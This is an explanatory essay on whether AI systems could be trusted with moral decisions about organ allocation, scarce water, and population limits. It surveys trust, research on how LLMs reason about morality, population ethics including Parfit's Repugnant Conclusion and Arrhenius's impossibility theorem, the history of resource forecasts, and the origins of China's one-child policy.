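# Could an advanced machine be trusted to answer moral questions about population, scarce resources and who should live?

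## What is being asked of the machine?

The answers to some moral questions determine who will be born, who will get water or medical treatment, and who will lose so that others can gain. Governments, water authorities and hospitals have always had to answer these questions, and computers already help with some of them. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, a paper by a team from Duke University and the University of Guelph, explains that about 100,000 people are waiting for a kidney in the United States alone, and that transplant centres use algorithms to help work out who comes first because the matching is too complex for a person to do unaided.

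More recently, people have begun asking moral questions directly of language models, AI systems that developers train on large amounts of text to produce text, then train further to answer as they want. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar write in *Beyond Verdicts* that these models already serve as moral advisers and as agents making ethical decisions. The philosopher Joshua May told UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service, that in recent studies many ordinary people preferred an AI's ethical reasoning to a human's, even to that of the New York Times ethics column. May doubts that this preference shows much about whether the systems understand the questions.

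### Three cases

A country's farmland, water and fuel are running down while its population grows, and its government considers limiting how many children a couple may have.

Another government considers a policy that would leave most people somewhat better off and ruin a small minority.

A district does not have enough water for both its farms and its households, and in its hospital one kidney arrives for two patients.

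The kidney case is close to a real one. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* includes a transplant surgeon's account of a call at 3 a.m. A donor had died in a car crash, and the surgeon had a few minutes to say which of his patients would get the organ. He was groggy, had no time to read the charts, and presumably liked some patients more than others.

### The factual part and the moral part

Evidence could settle some of the questions in these cases, such as how much water the river will carry in a dry year, how many people the farmland can feed, and how long each patient would live with the kidney and without it. The answers may be very uncertain, but they exist, and we can later check a forecast against what happened. Measurement can't settle other questions, such as whether a household's litre of water counts for more than a farm's, whether a patient with three children has a stronger claim than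 one with none, or whether anyone loses out by never being born.

Organ allocation shows the difference between predicting an outcome and deciding what should count. J. Bradley Segal, in *Can algorithms make the rationing of care more equitable and just?*, compares livers with kidneys. The liver list ranks patients by a score that predicts death within three months, so the sickest go first. The kidney list gives priority to those who have waited longest. Doctors could estimate the risk of death for both groups, and the two systems differ in what someone decided should count.

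The line is not always this clear. Segal also describes an emergency department with one scanner and two patients. One has trouble speaking and may be having a stroke, and the other is barely conscious after a car crash and may be bleeding inside the skull. Everyone accepts that the most urgent case goes first, but that rule doesn't settle which case is more urgent. Segal treats this largely as a gap in prognosis that better data could fill, and it partly is. But someone still has to make a moral choice about whether "urgent" means the chance of dying within the hour or the amount of lasting disability that a quick scan would prevent. Measuring "quality of life after the transplant", which most people in the Duke and Guelph team's surveys wanted to count, also requires a view about what makes a life go well.

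### Welfare and aggregation

Formulas for these cases nearly always start with a number for each person's welfare, meaning how well their life goes for them. They then need aggregation, a way to combine different people's gains and losses into one overall verdict.

Suppose the policy that helps most people and ruins a few applied to just ten people, each with a welfare of 10. It would raise nine of them to 12 and lower the tenth to 1.

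| Way of combining | Before | After | Verdict on the policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add up everyone's welfare | 100 | 109 | Adopt |
| Look only at the worst-off person | 10 | 1 | Reject |
| Add up the square roots of welfare | 31.6 | 32.2 | Adopt |
| Add up the (natural) logarithms of welfare | 23.0 | 22.4 | Reject |

Square roots and logarithms both give extra weight to people who are badly off, since a step from 1 to 2 adds more to the total than a step from 11 to 12. Logarithms give them even more weight, enough to reverse the result here. So two people who agree that the worse-off should count for more can still disagree about this policy, and a computer's ability to do all four sums quickly gives them no reason to prefer one sum over another.

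The inputs also depend on choices, such as somebody's decision that ruin is worth 1 on this scale. If it were worth minus 20, the total after the policy would be 88, and plain addition would also reject the policy. Limits on births make the totals harder to compare, because the totals before and after cover different people, and comparing them requires a theory of population.

### Calculator, adviser, decider

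Asking a machine to "answer" one of these questions can mean three quite different things.

Used as a calculator, the machine works out consequences. In the dry district it would forecast the river's flow and estimate how each way of sharing the water would affect harvests and household supply, and people would choose the rule. Segal defends algorithms for rationing in roughly this role. His argument doesn't depend on a particular view of justice, since a hospital could program in whichever principle it had chosen. He expects algorithms to make rationing more consistent. Two doctors competing for a scarce bed may each overstate how ill their own patient is, and a doctor who feels bound to the patient in front of her may give that patient more than the rule allows. A program would apply the rule the same way whoever was on duty. Segal adds that hospitals should not ration care this way until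 the technology is much more mature.

An adviser goes further and offers a view about what ought to happen. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* sketches one for the surgeon at 3 a.m. The designers would first ask people which features of a patient should and should not matter. They would then have the surgeon choose between patients in hundreds of hypothetical cases and train a program on her choices. They would also estimate how ignorance, confusion and bias had affected those choices, so that the program could predict what she would choose without them. On the night, the surgeon forms her own view and then runs the program. If its answer matches hers, she can be more confident. If it differs, she has a reason to stop and think, or to call the ethics committee if there is time. The doctor still decides, and the designers do not claim that the program's answer is truly right. *Large language model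 attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* reports that other scholars would give the adviser an even smaller role, in which it prompts people to examine a dilemma for themselves rather than giving them a ruling.

A decider's choice takes effect without a person reviewing it first. For example, a valve opens, or a kidney goes to the second patient. Researchers already test language models in simulated jobs like this. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) had models play a monitoring agent at an industrial site where a chemical leak is developing. The agent can enter a code to intervene or wait for the legal review that its instructions call for.

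A machine's success in one role is weak evidence that it will succeed in the next. Hydrologists can check a forecast against the river a year later, but there is no comparable check on a verdict about who should have had the water. An adviser, unlike a calculator, must also notice what matters in a case before anyone has pointed it out. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) found that language models generally reasoned better than non-expert people about standard ethical vignettes. It also warned that such vignettes already pick out the morally relevant features, so the scores probably overstate the models' ability. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) is more favourable. It found that marking schemes written by leading models for moral cases covered 83 to 89 per cent of the considerations in schemes written by people. This is decent evidence that a model can list what bears on a case, but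 much weaker evidence that it would weigh those considerations well. It also gives the model no legitimacy, meaning the right to impose a decision, which is separate from whether the decision is correct.

### Relying on a device and trusting an agent

Most philosophers treat trust as reliance with something added. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* gives the example of an alarm clock, whose owner relies on it and may feel disappointed when it breaks, but not betrayed. The entry also describes trusting someone as trusting them to do a particular thing, which requires believing that they are competent and willing to do it. A patient may trust a surgeon to transplant a kidney but not to invest her savings. Similarly, someone may trust a machine to forecast well but not to make moral judgments.

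Philosophers disagree about what trust requires beyond reliance, and on some accounts the requirement rules machines out altogether. Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, argues that people can rely on AI systems but cannot trust them. A system has no motives, so it has no goodwill towards a patient. It also cannot bear blame. If a wrong diagnosis kills someone, people will blame the designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital. The goodwill argument seems weaker, because people arguably trust strangers without presuming any goodwill, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. The blame argument is harder to answer, because the patient who does not get the kidney can reasonably demand an explanation from someone who could have chosen otherwise.

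Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, accept that AI systems lack motives but still want to keep the word "trust". They point out that mere reliance suits things that behave with law-like regularity, which AI systems often do not, and that people can also trust a system indirectly, through those who built it. They argue that a user's trust is well directed when the assistant is capable of its task and aligned with the user's values and interests, which requires a developer with the competence and motives to make it so. Their example is an assistant that seems to book holidays like a helpful friend, while its design favours airlines and hotels that have paid for access. Their insistence on examining the developer is more striking because most of them work at Google DeepMind, which develops such systems.

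Their account fits an assistant with one user better than it fits the cases here. In the hospital, the surgeon is the user, though two other people have the most at stake. Farmers and townspeople want different things from the same river. Anyone who demands that the machine's aims fit "ours" has to say whose aims they mean, because the people affected disagree in each of the three cases.

Writing about companies in *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017), the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that the goal should be well-placed trust and well-placed mistrust, and that simply getting people to trust more is risky. She asks for honesty, competence, and reliability in both. The same point applies to machines. A hospital or government considering relying on one would need evidence that it is competent at the particular task. It would also need evidence of honesty,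 which for a machine presumably means that the reasons and confidence it displays match what actually produced the answer. The hospital or government would have to show that the machine's aims fit those of the people affected, including the ones who lose. It would also need answerability, meaning a person or body who must explain the decision, can correct it, and takes the blame if it was wrong. If Hatherley is right, people will have to provide that answerability themselves.

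### Where a language model's moral answers come from

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a huge amount of writing, much of it containing moral opinions. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* cites earlier work in which models learned human-like moral biases that reflect existing social norms. The training text also includes classic moral dilemmas and published commentary on them. May told UAB Reporter that the models have essentially memorised the internet, so a good answer to a well-known test question may be mostly recall.

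Further training then changes which answers the model is likely to give. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answers they prefer more likely. Developers may also use a method called Constitutional AI, in which a model judges and revises answers against a written set of principles.

Aggregation happens again at this stage, usually without anyone mentioning it. Raters disagree, often for reasons that the data do not record. Libert and colleagues cite a finding that training on such ratings in effect combines them by the Borda rule, a voting method in which an option scores by how many rivals it beats. Anyone who trains a machine this way is therefore using that rule, whether or not they would choose it as a fair way to combine moral views about who should get a kidney.

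The last influence is the wording of the question. Libert and colleagues wrote five versions of each scenario in their simulated jobs, keeping every number and every morally relevant fact the same. They combined each version with five levels of stakes and ran every combination 100 times on each of nine models. Rewording alone changed how often a model chose a given action by as much as 99 percentage points, and for eight of the nine models the largest shift was more than 50 points. Steadiness in one job also did not predict steadiness in another. On a combined score from 0 to 1 for consistent and sensible choices, Llama 3.3 got 1.00 on the chemical leak and 0.36 when deciding how openly to answer a customer's question about data policies.

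Three scripted scenarios with one yes-or-no choice each are a small sample, and newer models may be steadier. The results also don't establish why the answers change with the wording. A model may have a fairly settled way of judging that its answers reflect imperfectly, in which case training it to ignore irrelevant wording could help. Or it may have no settled way of judging, and its judgments may simply depend on wording. Libert and colleagues regard both explanations as compatible with their data. In either case, a surgeon who typed in her question once, in her own words, would learn little about what the same model would have told a colleague who phrased it differently.

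## Can a machine work out how many people there should be?

A government considering a limit on births needs a population axiology, a theory that ranks outcomes that differ in how many people exist or who they are. Philosophers and economists have written several of these theories as formulas, and the simplest require only basic arithmetic.

### Three formulas

The formulas need a zero point for welfare. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, puts it at a life with the same welfare as one that contains nothing good or bad. Lives above zero are worth living, and lives below it are bad for the people who live them. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, set out the three best-known views, which amount to the following:

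- **Total view:** value = the sum of everyone's welfare.
- **Average view:** value = the sum of everyone's welfare ÷ the number of people.
- **Critical-level view:** value = the sum of everyone's welfare − (*c* × the number of people). Here *c* is the critical level, the welfare a new person must exceed for their existence to make the world better.

Suppose a planet could support 2 billion people at welfare 50, 8 billion at 20, or 40 billion at 5. The total and critical-level scores below are in billions.

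| Population | Total view | Average view | Critical level of 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small: 2 billion at 50 | 100 | **50** | 92 |
| Middle: 8 billion at 20 | 160 | 20 | **128** |
| Large: 40 billion at 5 | **200** | 5 | 40 |

All three columns use the same facts, and each has a different winner.

Those facts don't fix the critical level at 4. Large wins if it is below 1.25, Middle wins between 1.25 and 10, and Small wins above 10. The total view is just as sensitive to the position of zero, the point where a life stops being worth living, and a forecast of harvests and incomes can't settle where that is. If the scale rated every life 2 points too high, the true figures would be 48, 18 and 3, the totals would be 96, 144 and 120, and Middle would beat Large.

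As a theory about the whole world, the average view has to count the welfare of everyone who ever lives. Suppose 100 billion people had already lived, at an average welfare of 4. Including them changes the three averages to about 4.9, 5.2 and 4.3, so Middle overtakes Small. Tarsney and Thomas prove more generally that if enough people exist whatever we choose, the average view agrees with a critical-level view whose critical level is the average welfare of those people. They argue that this background population, which may include animals, is substantially larger than the present human population. Anyone programming the average view into a machine would therefore need to estimate the welfare of past people, and perhaps of animals.

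### The mere addition argument

On the total view, Large is better than Small even though everyone in Small has a far better life, because a large enough population can always make up for lower welfare, however low it goes. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion in his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984): for any population of at least ten billion people with very good lives, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living.

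The obvious response is to blame the total view. But Parfit also found a route to the same place that doesn't assume it, the mere addition argument. With the populations above, it runs like this:

1. Start with Small. Add 6 billion people at welfare 5, living so far away that they don't affect anyone already there. Nobody has lost anything, and the new people have lives worth living. The mixed population therefore seems no worse than Small.
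2. Compare the mixed population with Middle. Both contain 8 billion people. The mixed population has a total of 130 and an average of 16.25, while Middle has a total of 160, an average of 20 and perfect equality. Middle seems better.
3. If Middle is better than the mixed population, and the mixed population is at least as good as Small, then Middle is better than Small.
4. Do it again. Add 32 billion people at welfare 1 to Middle, which gives a total of 192 and an average of 4.8. Large has the same number of people, a total of 200, an average of 5 and perfect equality. So Large is better than Middle, and therefore better than Small.

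Further rounds can bring welfare as close to zero as anyone likes.

The argument has three premises. The first is that adding people with lives worth living doesn't make things worse if no one else is affected. The second is that an equal population is better than an unequal one of the same size with lower average wellbeing. The third is that "better than" is transitive, meaning that if one population is better than a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is better than the third. Anyone who accepts all three premises and thinks any two populations can be ranked must accept the Repugnant Conclusion.

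### What it costs to stop the argument

Supporters of the average view reject the first premise, since adding 6 billion people at welfare 5 lowers the average from 50 to 16.25. But this view leads to what Arrhenius named the Sadistic Conclusion, that it can be better to add people with bad lives than people with good ones. Sakamoto (2024), in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, gives an example with ten people at welfare 10. Adding 100 people at welfare 1 would lower the average to about 1.8, but adding one person at minus 1 would lower it only to 9, so the average view implies that we should prefer to create the one person whose life is bad. Parfit described an even worse case, in which most people's lives are much worse than nothing and their children would suffer slightly less than they do. Having those children would raise the average.

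With a critical level of 4, newcomers at welfare 5 each add 1 to the value of the world, so the argument's first step, from Small to Middle, succeeds. Newcomers at welfare 1 each subtract 3, so the second step fails and Middle ranks highest in the table. But this view also leads to the Sadistic Conclusion. Adding two people at welfare 1 would lower the score by 6, while adding one person at minus 1 would lower it by only 5. Arrhenius points out that there is no limit to how bad the added lives can be. Adding a million people at minus 100, whose lives are presumably torture, would lower the score by 104 million. Adding 35 million people at welfare 1, all with lives worth living, would lower it by 105 million, which is worse.

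The critical level doesn't remove the Repugnant Conclusion entirely, either. A population of 130 billion people at welfare 5 would score 130, more than anything in the table. Parfit (2016) calls this a weaker form of the conclusion, and thinks it would be significantly less repugnant if lives just above the critical level were reasonably good. But raising the level to ensure this puts more worthwhile lives below it, and each of those lives then counts as making the world worse.

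Yew-Kwang Ng proposed a compromise in which extra people count for less as the population grows, so his formula behaves like the total view for small populations and like the average view for large ones. Arrhenius tests it on a single person at welfare 100, with each extra person counting for nine tenths as much as the one before. Adding two people at welfare 1 gives a score of about 92, while adding one person at minus 1 gives about 94. The formula therefore ranks adding the person with negative welfare higher, which is the Sadistic Conclusion again.

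Theodore Sider's formula keeps the first premise and gives up the second. It ranks people with good lives from best off to worst off and gives each person's welfare less weight than that of the person above. If each weight is half the one before, two people at welfare 10 score 15, while one at 13 and one at 5 score 15.5. The unequal pair scores higher even though it has less total welfare. Results like this are why Sider doesn't defend the formula.

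Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have questioned transitivity. Someone who rejects it can say that Small is better than Middle and Middle is better than the mixed population, but that the mixed population is no worse than Small. If strict improvements could also form a cycle, a government might find that every option it had was worse than some other.

In *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, Parent and Benzmüller (2024) encoded the paradox in Isabelle/HOL, software that checks and searches for logical proofs. They argue that the contradiction can be removed without abandoning transitivity completely. A weaker rule that only forbids circles in which each option is strictly better than the next is enough, though at least one other way of weakening transitivity is not. The software lets someone with little training in logic change an assumption and quickly see whether the contradiction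 remains, but it can't determine which assumption to change. Parent and Benzmüller leave the question of how persuasive the Repugnant Conclusion is to philosophy and ethics.

### People who might never exist

Another response is to reject the formulas' starting assumption. On person-affecting views, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. On these views, a person who is never born loses nothing, so a world without them isn't worse on their account. Jan Narveson put it that we should favour making people happy and be neutral about making happy people.

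That neutrality is hard to turn into a ranking. Suppose adding a person at welfare 5 leaves the world exactly as good as before, and so does adding the same person at welfare 20. Then the two resulting worlds must be equally good, even though the second is better for that person and worse for nobody. So "neutral" can't mean "equally good". It might mean that nobody can rank a world with the extra person against the world without them, but then the theory can't guide many decisions about births.

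Most people are not neutral about miserable lives, however. The procreation asymmetry is the claim that we have a strong reason not to create someone whose life would be worse than no life, but little or no reason to create someone merely because their life would be good. This seems right to many people when they consider a couple deciding whether to have a child. It is much harder to justify, because we have to explain why a future child's suffering counts against having the child if the child's happiness doesn't count in favour.

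One answer is that a miserable child would have a complaint, whereas a child who would have been happy but is never born has none. But in a country with a million births, a few children will almost certainly have terrible lives. A machine that counted their suffering but not the happiness of the rest would recommend no births at all, unless existing people gained enough from having children. Defenders of the asymmetry can let happy lives offset miserable ones without giving anyone a reason to create happy lives for their own sake. That seems more sensible, but it requires another moral decision about how much happiness offsets how much misery.

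The non-identity problem is a more serious difficulty for person-affecting views, and it applies directly to the country whose farmland, water and fuel are running down. Parfit imagines a community choosing whether to conserve its resources or deplete them. Depletion would make life slightly better at first and then much worse for many centuries. Most people think this long decline is a strong reason against depletion.

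But the policy also affects who is born. People will take different jobs, meet different partners and have children at different times, and a child conceived even a few months later would be a different child. After a century or two, perhaps nobody alive would have existed under the other policy. Suppose the people born after depletion have poor lives that are still worth living. They can't say that depletion made them worse off, because under conservation they would never have existed. If an outcome can be worse only by being worse for someone, the objection to depletion seems to disappear.

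Parfit concluded that the objection still stands. He argued that if the same number of people would exist either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than the people who would have lived instead. The total, average and critical-level formulas all support this. Given a choice between 8 billion people at welfare 10 and a different 8 billion at 20, all three rank the second group higher, and nobody has to identify anyone who was harmed. This advantage disappears once the policies also change the number of people, as real resource policies probably would, because the formulas can then give different answers.

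### What Arrhenius proved

Perhaps nobody has found the right formula yet, and a powerful enough computer could. Arrhenius's theorem rules this out for a particular set of requirements. He considers rankings that depend only on people's welfare, that are transitive, and that cover every pair of possible populations. He then lists six conditions:

- If two populations are the same size, and everyone in one is better off than anyone in the other, the first is better.
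- If adding some people who are worse off than everyone else would be bad, adding more people who are even worse off is at least as bad.
- One slightly bad life can be outweighed. For some number of people, adding that many excellent lives and one slightly bad life is at least as good as adding the same total number of lives barely worth living.
- The ranking avoids the Repugnant Conclusion.
- It avoids the Sadistic Conclusion.
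- It never puts an equal population below an unequal one of the same size with a lower average.

The proof builds a cycle of comparisons between populations. It uses four welfare levels, numbered 1 to 4, at which life is barely worth living, and a group of people with excellent lives. This group is chosen so that no number of barely worthwhile lives would be better. Such a group must exist if the ranking avoids the Repugnant Conclusion.

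1. A huge population at level 2 is at least as good as one of the same size with some excellent lives, everyone else at level 1, and a lower average. This follows from the condition about equality.
2. That unequal population is at least as good as the same excellent lives plus one slightly bad life, because otherwise the ranking would be sadistic.
3. The excellent lives plus one slightly bad life are at least as good as a population that replaces the bad life and some of the excellent ones with people at level 4. This is the condition about outweighing.
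4. The result is at least as good as replacing the people at level 4 with a much larger number at level 3. This step uses the condition about adding worse-off people, together with those about equality and the Repugnant Conclusion.
5. This last population is better than the huge population at level 2, because it is the same size and everyone in it is better off.

So the huge population at level 2 is better than itself, which is impossible.

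The theorem proves that no complete ranking based only on welfare meets all six conditions. A machine with more computing power couldn't find one, just as it couldn't find the largest whole number. A ranking that a machine learns from millions of human judgements can't meet all six either. Even if its answers satisfied every condition in every case anyone tried, they would contradict each other in other cases.

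The theorem doesn't show which condition is false. It concerns rankings of all possible populations, so it doesn't prevent anyone from ranking just Small, Middle and Large. It also doesn't rule out theories in which things besides welfare matter, such as fairness or rights.

### Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion

Some philosophers, including Torbjörn Tännsjö and Michael Huemer, accept the Repugnant Conclusion, which the total view implies. In 2021 the journal *Utilitas* published *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, a joint statement by 29 philosophers, economists and others, including Zuber and Venkatesh. They hold different views on the conclusion but think the field has paid it too much attention. They agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the conclusion, and that we shouldn't doubt that ethics makes sense just because many plausible principles imply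 it. They also agree that a theory's other features matter and may be decisive.

The statement's signatories claim only that a theory of population ethics shouldn't be rejected just because it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. They don't endorse the conclusion, the total view or any population policy, and they take no position on whether avoiding the conclusion is desirable. A developer who programmed the total view into a machine couldn't claim their approval.

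They also disagree about the reasons. Some think our intuitions about the conclusion are unreliable because we can't picture billions of lives, may imagine ourselves among the lucky few, and may hear "barely worth living" as "bad". This is a fair worry, but it also applies to the premises of the mere addition argument, which rely on intuitions about billions of people too. Other signatories note that person-affecting views don't necessarily avoid the conclusion. If nobody in Large would have existed in Small, a person-affecting view may give no reason to prefer Small.

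Late in his life, Parfit called his earlier reasoning a "mistake", because an implausible conclusion isn't enough to justify rejecting a strong argument. If he was right, the conclusion is easier to accept. But anyone who accepts it by adopting the total view must also accept that a population with a billion people at welfare minus 50 and 200 billion at welfare 1 is better than Small, because its total welfare is 150 billion and Small's is 100 billion. Philosophers call this the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Arrhenius used a condition only slightly stronger than avoiding this conclusion in a later impossibility theorem, in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011).

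### Dropping a condition

Sakamoto shows that a ranking can avoid both the Repugnant and the Sadistic Conclusion while keeping several standard requirements, including that making someone better off at nobody else's expense is an improvement. His formula adds two parts. The first is a sum of everyone's welfare, adjusted to favour the worse off and then transformed to stay below a fixed ceiling. The second is the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of everyone's welfare multiplied together, where *n* is the number of people. If anyone's welfare is zero or below, this second part is zero.

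The ceiling stops a population from winning on size alone. If the ceiling is 10, any large population with good lives gets close to 10 from the first part, so the second part decides which ranks higher. Small scores about 60, compared with 15 for Large. Adding someone with a bad life lowers the first part and reduces the second to zero, so it can never score higher than adding someone with a good life.

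Under this formula, adding one person at exactly zero, whose life is neither good nor bad, to trillions of people at welfare 50 lowers the score from about 60 to about 10. A large population at welfare 1 then does better, with about 11. Making the trillions even happier can't make up for this drop, because the first part of the formula is already near its maximum. The formula escapes Arrhenius's theorem by violating the condition that excellent lives can outweigh one slightly bad one. Sakamoto himself calls this sort of result unacceptable, and he proves that somewhat stronger bans on the two conclusions bring the impossibility back. His paper is mainly useful for showing how much a formula may have to give up to avoid both conclusions.

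### Leaving some populations unranked

Arrhenius's proof assumes a ranking that covers every pair of populations, so another way to avoid its conclusion is to leave some pairs unranked. A simple method is to replace the single critical level with a range, and to call one population better only if it scores higher at every level in the range. With a range from 2 to 8, Middle still ranks above both Small and Large, but the method can't rank Small against Large. With a range from 0 to 12, the method can't rank any two of the three.

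Leaving some comparisons open seems more honest than choosing a level of exactly 4, and a machine could easily report which ones it had left open. But Arrhenius sees no clear reason why, if welfare is all that matters and can be compared between people, a population with excellent lives should be impossible to compare with one whose lives are barely worth living. One of Sakamoto's impossibility theorems also holds without a complete ranking. And a government that has to choose a policy will still choose one, even if the ranking doesn't compare the options.

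### Spreading belief over several theories

A person who can't decide between the theories might assign each a probability of being correct and look for the option that does best overall. This is one way of acting under moral uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what matters as well as about what will happen. A machine could do the sums instantly, but it would first need a way to put the theories on a common scale.

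Suppose someone finds the total view, the average view and a critical level of 4 equally likely. One method scores each theory's best option 1, its worst 0, and the remaining option proportionally in between. The average scores are 0.53 for Small, 0.64 for Middle and 0.33 for Large, so Middle ranks first. Another method multiplies the average view's scores by 8 billion people, to put them in the same units as the others. The average scores become 197, 149 and 93, so Small ranks first. The probabilities are the same in both cases, and the three theories don't determine which method is right.

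Unbounded numbers cause trouble for the second method too. Suppose the person is 99 per cent sure of the average view and gives the total view only 1 per cent, and replace Large with 40 trillion people at welfare 5. The new population scores about 2,040 and Small about 397, so the result depends on a theory the person almost entirely rejects. Following only the most probable theory would avoid this, but that theory could have just a 40 per cent chance of being right and be contradicted by all the others.

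These methods are most useful when the theories already agree. Some of the *Utilitas* signatories think that, in every decision anyone will really face, theories that imply the Repugnant Conclusion may lead to the same choice as theories that avoid it. A machine could test that for a particular policy by running each formula across a wide range of critical levels and zero points and reporting whether the best option changes. It would not change in the choice between 8 billion people at welfare 10 and 8 billion at 20. For Small, Middle and Large, it changes as the critical level varies between 1 and 11, and someone would still have to decide which part of that range is right.

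## Could a forecast of resource decline justify limits on having children?

Even a government that knew which population was best would need a further argument before it stopped people having the children they want. For the country whose farmland, water and fuel are running down, that argument has four premises:

1. If births continue at the current rate, resources will fall below what people need.
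2. Fewer births would prevent the shortage.
3. No milder measure would prevent it.
4. The harm avoided is worse than the loss of freedom.

A machine could help to test much of this, but not all of it.

| Premise | What a machine could test | What it could not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resources will fall below need | Future harvests, river flows, fuel supplies and numbers of people | How much counts as "need" |
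| Fewer births would prevent this | How fast the population would change, and how much less it would use | Very little in principle, though nobody can observe the country without the policy |
| No milder measure would | The likely effects of schooling, contraception, taxes or rationing | Which measures are milder, and who should bear their costs |
| The harm avoided is worse | How many people would go hungry, and how many would suffer under enforcement | How to weigh one against the other, and whether a right may be weighed at all |

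How much limits on births would ease a shortage depends heavily on when the shortage is expected. Suppose a country has 30 births a year for every 1,000 people and cuts them by a third. After ten years its population would be roughly a tenth smaller than it would have been, and the difference would be entirely children under ten. Limits on births therefore can't do much about a shortage expected in the next decade. They could do far more about one expected in sixty years, but forecasts that far ahead are much less reliable.

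Demand also depends on how much each person uses. Frank Swiaczny of Germany's Federal Institute for Population Research says in dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst* that the wealthiest tenth of the world's people account for about half of resource use, and the poorer half for less than a tenth. If the wealthiest tenth halved their use, the total would fall by about a quarter, more than if the poorer half had never existed.

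### How forecasts of scarcity have fared

The best-known forecast of this kind is *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and two colleagues wrote for the Club of Rome, a group of scientists, officials and business leaders. Their computer model, World3, simulated population, food, industrial output, pollution and non-renewable resources, linked by feedback loops. A larger population has more children, and more factories make more machines for building factories, so both grow faster and faster until something limits them.

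In the computer model used for *The Limits to Growth*, growth ended in collapse before 2100 if past relationships continued. As the richest ores and fuels ran out, industry had to use more of its capital for extraction and had less left to replace worn-out machinery. Industrial output fell, farms that relied on fuel and fertiliser produced less, and death rates rose. Doubling the initial resources only delayed the collapse, which was then caused by pollution. The model reached a steady state only with limits on both population and industrial growth, along with measures such as recycling.

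*The Limits to Growth* presented these runs as illustrations of how the system behaves, so they are hard to score as predictions. In 2008 Graham Turner compared them with thirty years of data and found a good match with the standard run, which ends in collapse. In 2021 Gaya Herrington found closer matches with the run that doubled resources and with one that assumed very rapid technological progress and ended in a milder decline. But the runs look much alike until about 2020, so a good match up to then is weak evidence about what comes next.

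Many economists objected that World3 left out prices. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises, so people use less of it, recycle more, look for new deposits and switch to other materials. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon made a bet on this with the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who expected population growth to make resources scarcer. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought $200 worth of each. Simon would pay the difference if the same quantities cost more in 1990, after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich's side would pay it if they cost less. The world's population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, but all five prices fell in real terms, and Simon received $576.07.

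Simon's win is weaker evidence than it looks. In 2010, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski reran the bet over other ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won most of them. Metals also suit Simon's argument because somebody owns them and profits from finding more. Nobody owns the atmosphere, and a farmer who pays nothing for groundwater sees no price rise as it runs out.

Population forecasts have changed a great deal too. The United Nations' latest projection, *World Population Prospects 2024*, puts the chance that the world's population will peak this century at 80 per cent, up from about 30 per cent a decade earlier. Scoop's *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century* (2024) reports that the UN expects the population to grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion in 2100, which is 700 million fewer than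 the UN had forecast ten years before. The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie, in *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand as global population could peak* (2026), thinks the peak could come at 8.9 billion as early as 2053.

Reasonable estimates of the population peak differ by more than a billion people and about thirty years. Even if we knew the exact peak, we wouldn't know whether there will be enough food. According to dpa-AFX, experts think the Earth could feed 10.3 billion people under optimal conditions but not under present ones. Whether resources fall below need therefore depends partly on how people choose to farm and consume.

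### The missile scientist's projection

China's one-child policy is the main case of a government using a forecast of scarcity to justify limits on births. In the late 1970s, few people in China could make such a forecast. Sociology and demography had been "essentially demolished under Mao", the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh says in *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (UCI School of Social Sciences, 2010), but most defence scientists had kept working. One of them was Song Jian, a Soviet-trained missile scientist who specialised in cybernetics, the control of machine systems.

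A population projection moves each age group forward one year at a time. It subtracts the expected deaths and adds births, which depend on how many women are of childbearing age and how many children they have. A control engineer sees the number of births per woman as a variable to adjust, so he chooses a target population and then looks for the birth rates over time that would reach it.

Song's group calculated that if Chinese women had three children each for the next hundred years, the population would grow from about 1 billion in 1980 to 4.3 billion in 2080. The arithmetic is correct, since growth of about 1.5 per cent a year more than quadruples a population in a century. But Wang, Cai and colleagues (2018), in *Is Demography Just a Numerical Exercise?*, call the assumption of three children per woman implausible. Births per woman had fallen from 5.81 in 1970 to 2.75 in 1979, according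 to *Social norms and fertility intentions*. Song's scenario required the rate to rise immediately to three and stay there for a century. Yi Fuxian, a long-standing critic of the one-child policy, wrote in the Taipei Times (2023) that without any limits on births the population would have peaked at about 1.6 billion.

The group also proposed an optimal population for China of 700 million or less in about 2080. To get there, couples would have to average one child by 1985 and stay at that level for 20 to 40 years. Births would then rise slowly to about 2.1 per woman, the level that keeps a population steady. An optimal population depends on how well people ought to live and how much having a second child matters to them, so no measurement could have shown that 700 million was optimal.

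Greenhalgh thinks Song's influence was decisive. She argues in *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005) that he boldly and arbitrarily adapted the Club of Rome's work, then persuaded China's leaders that one child for almost everyone was the only solution. The publisher's summary of her book *Just One Child* describes a handful of aerospace engineers who "hijacked" policymaking. She told Marketplace (2010) that China had no reliable population data at the time and that the engineers ignored the human consequences. Song prevailed over the critic Liang Zhongtang, who argued in key meetings that rural families would find having a single child unthinkable.

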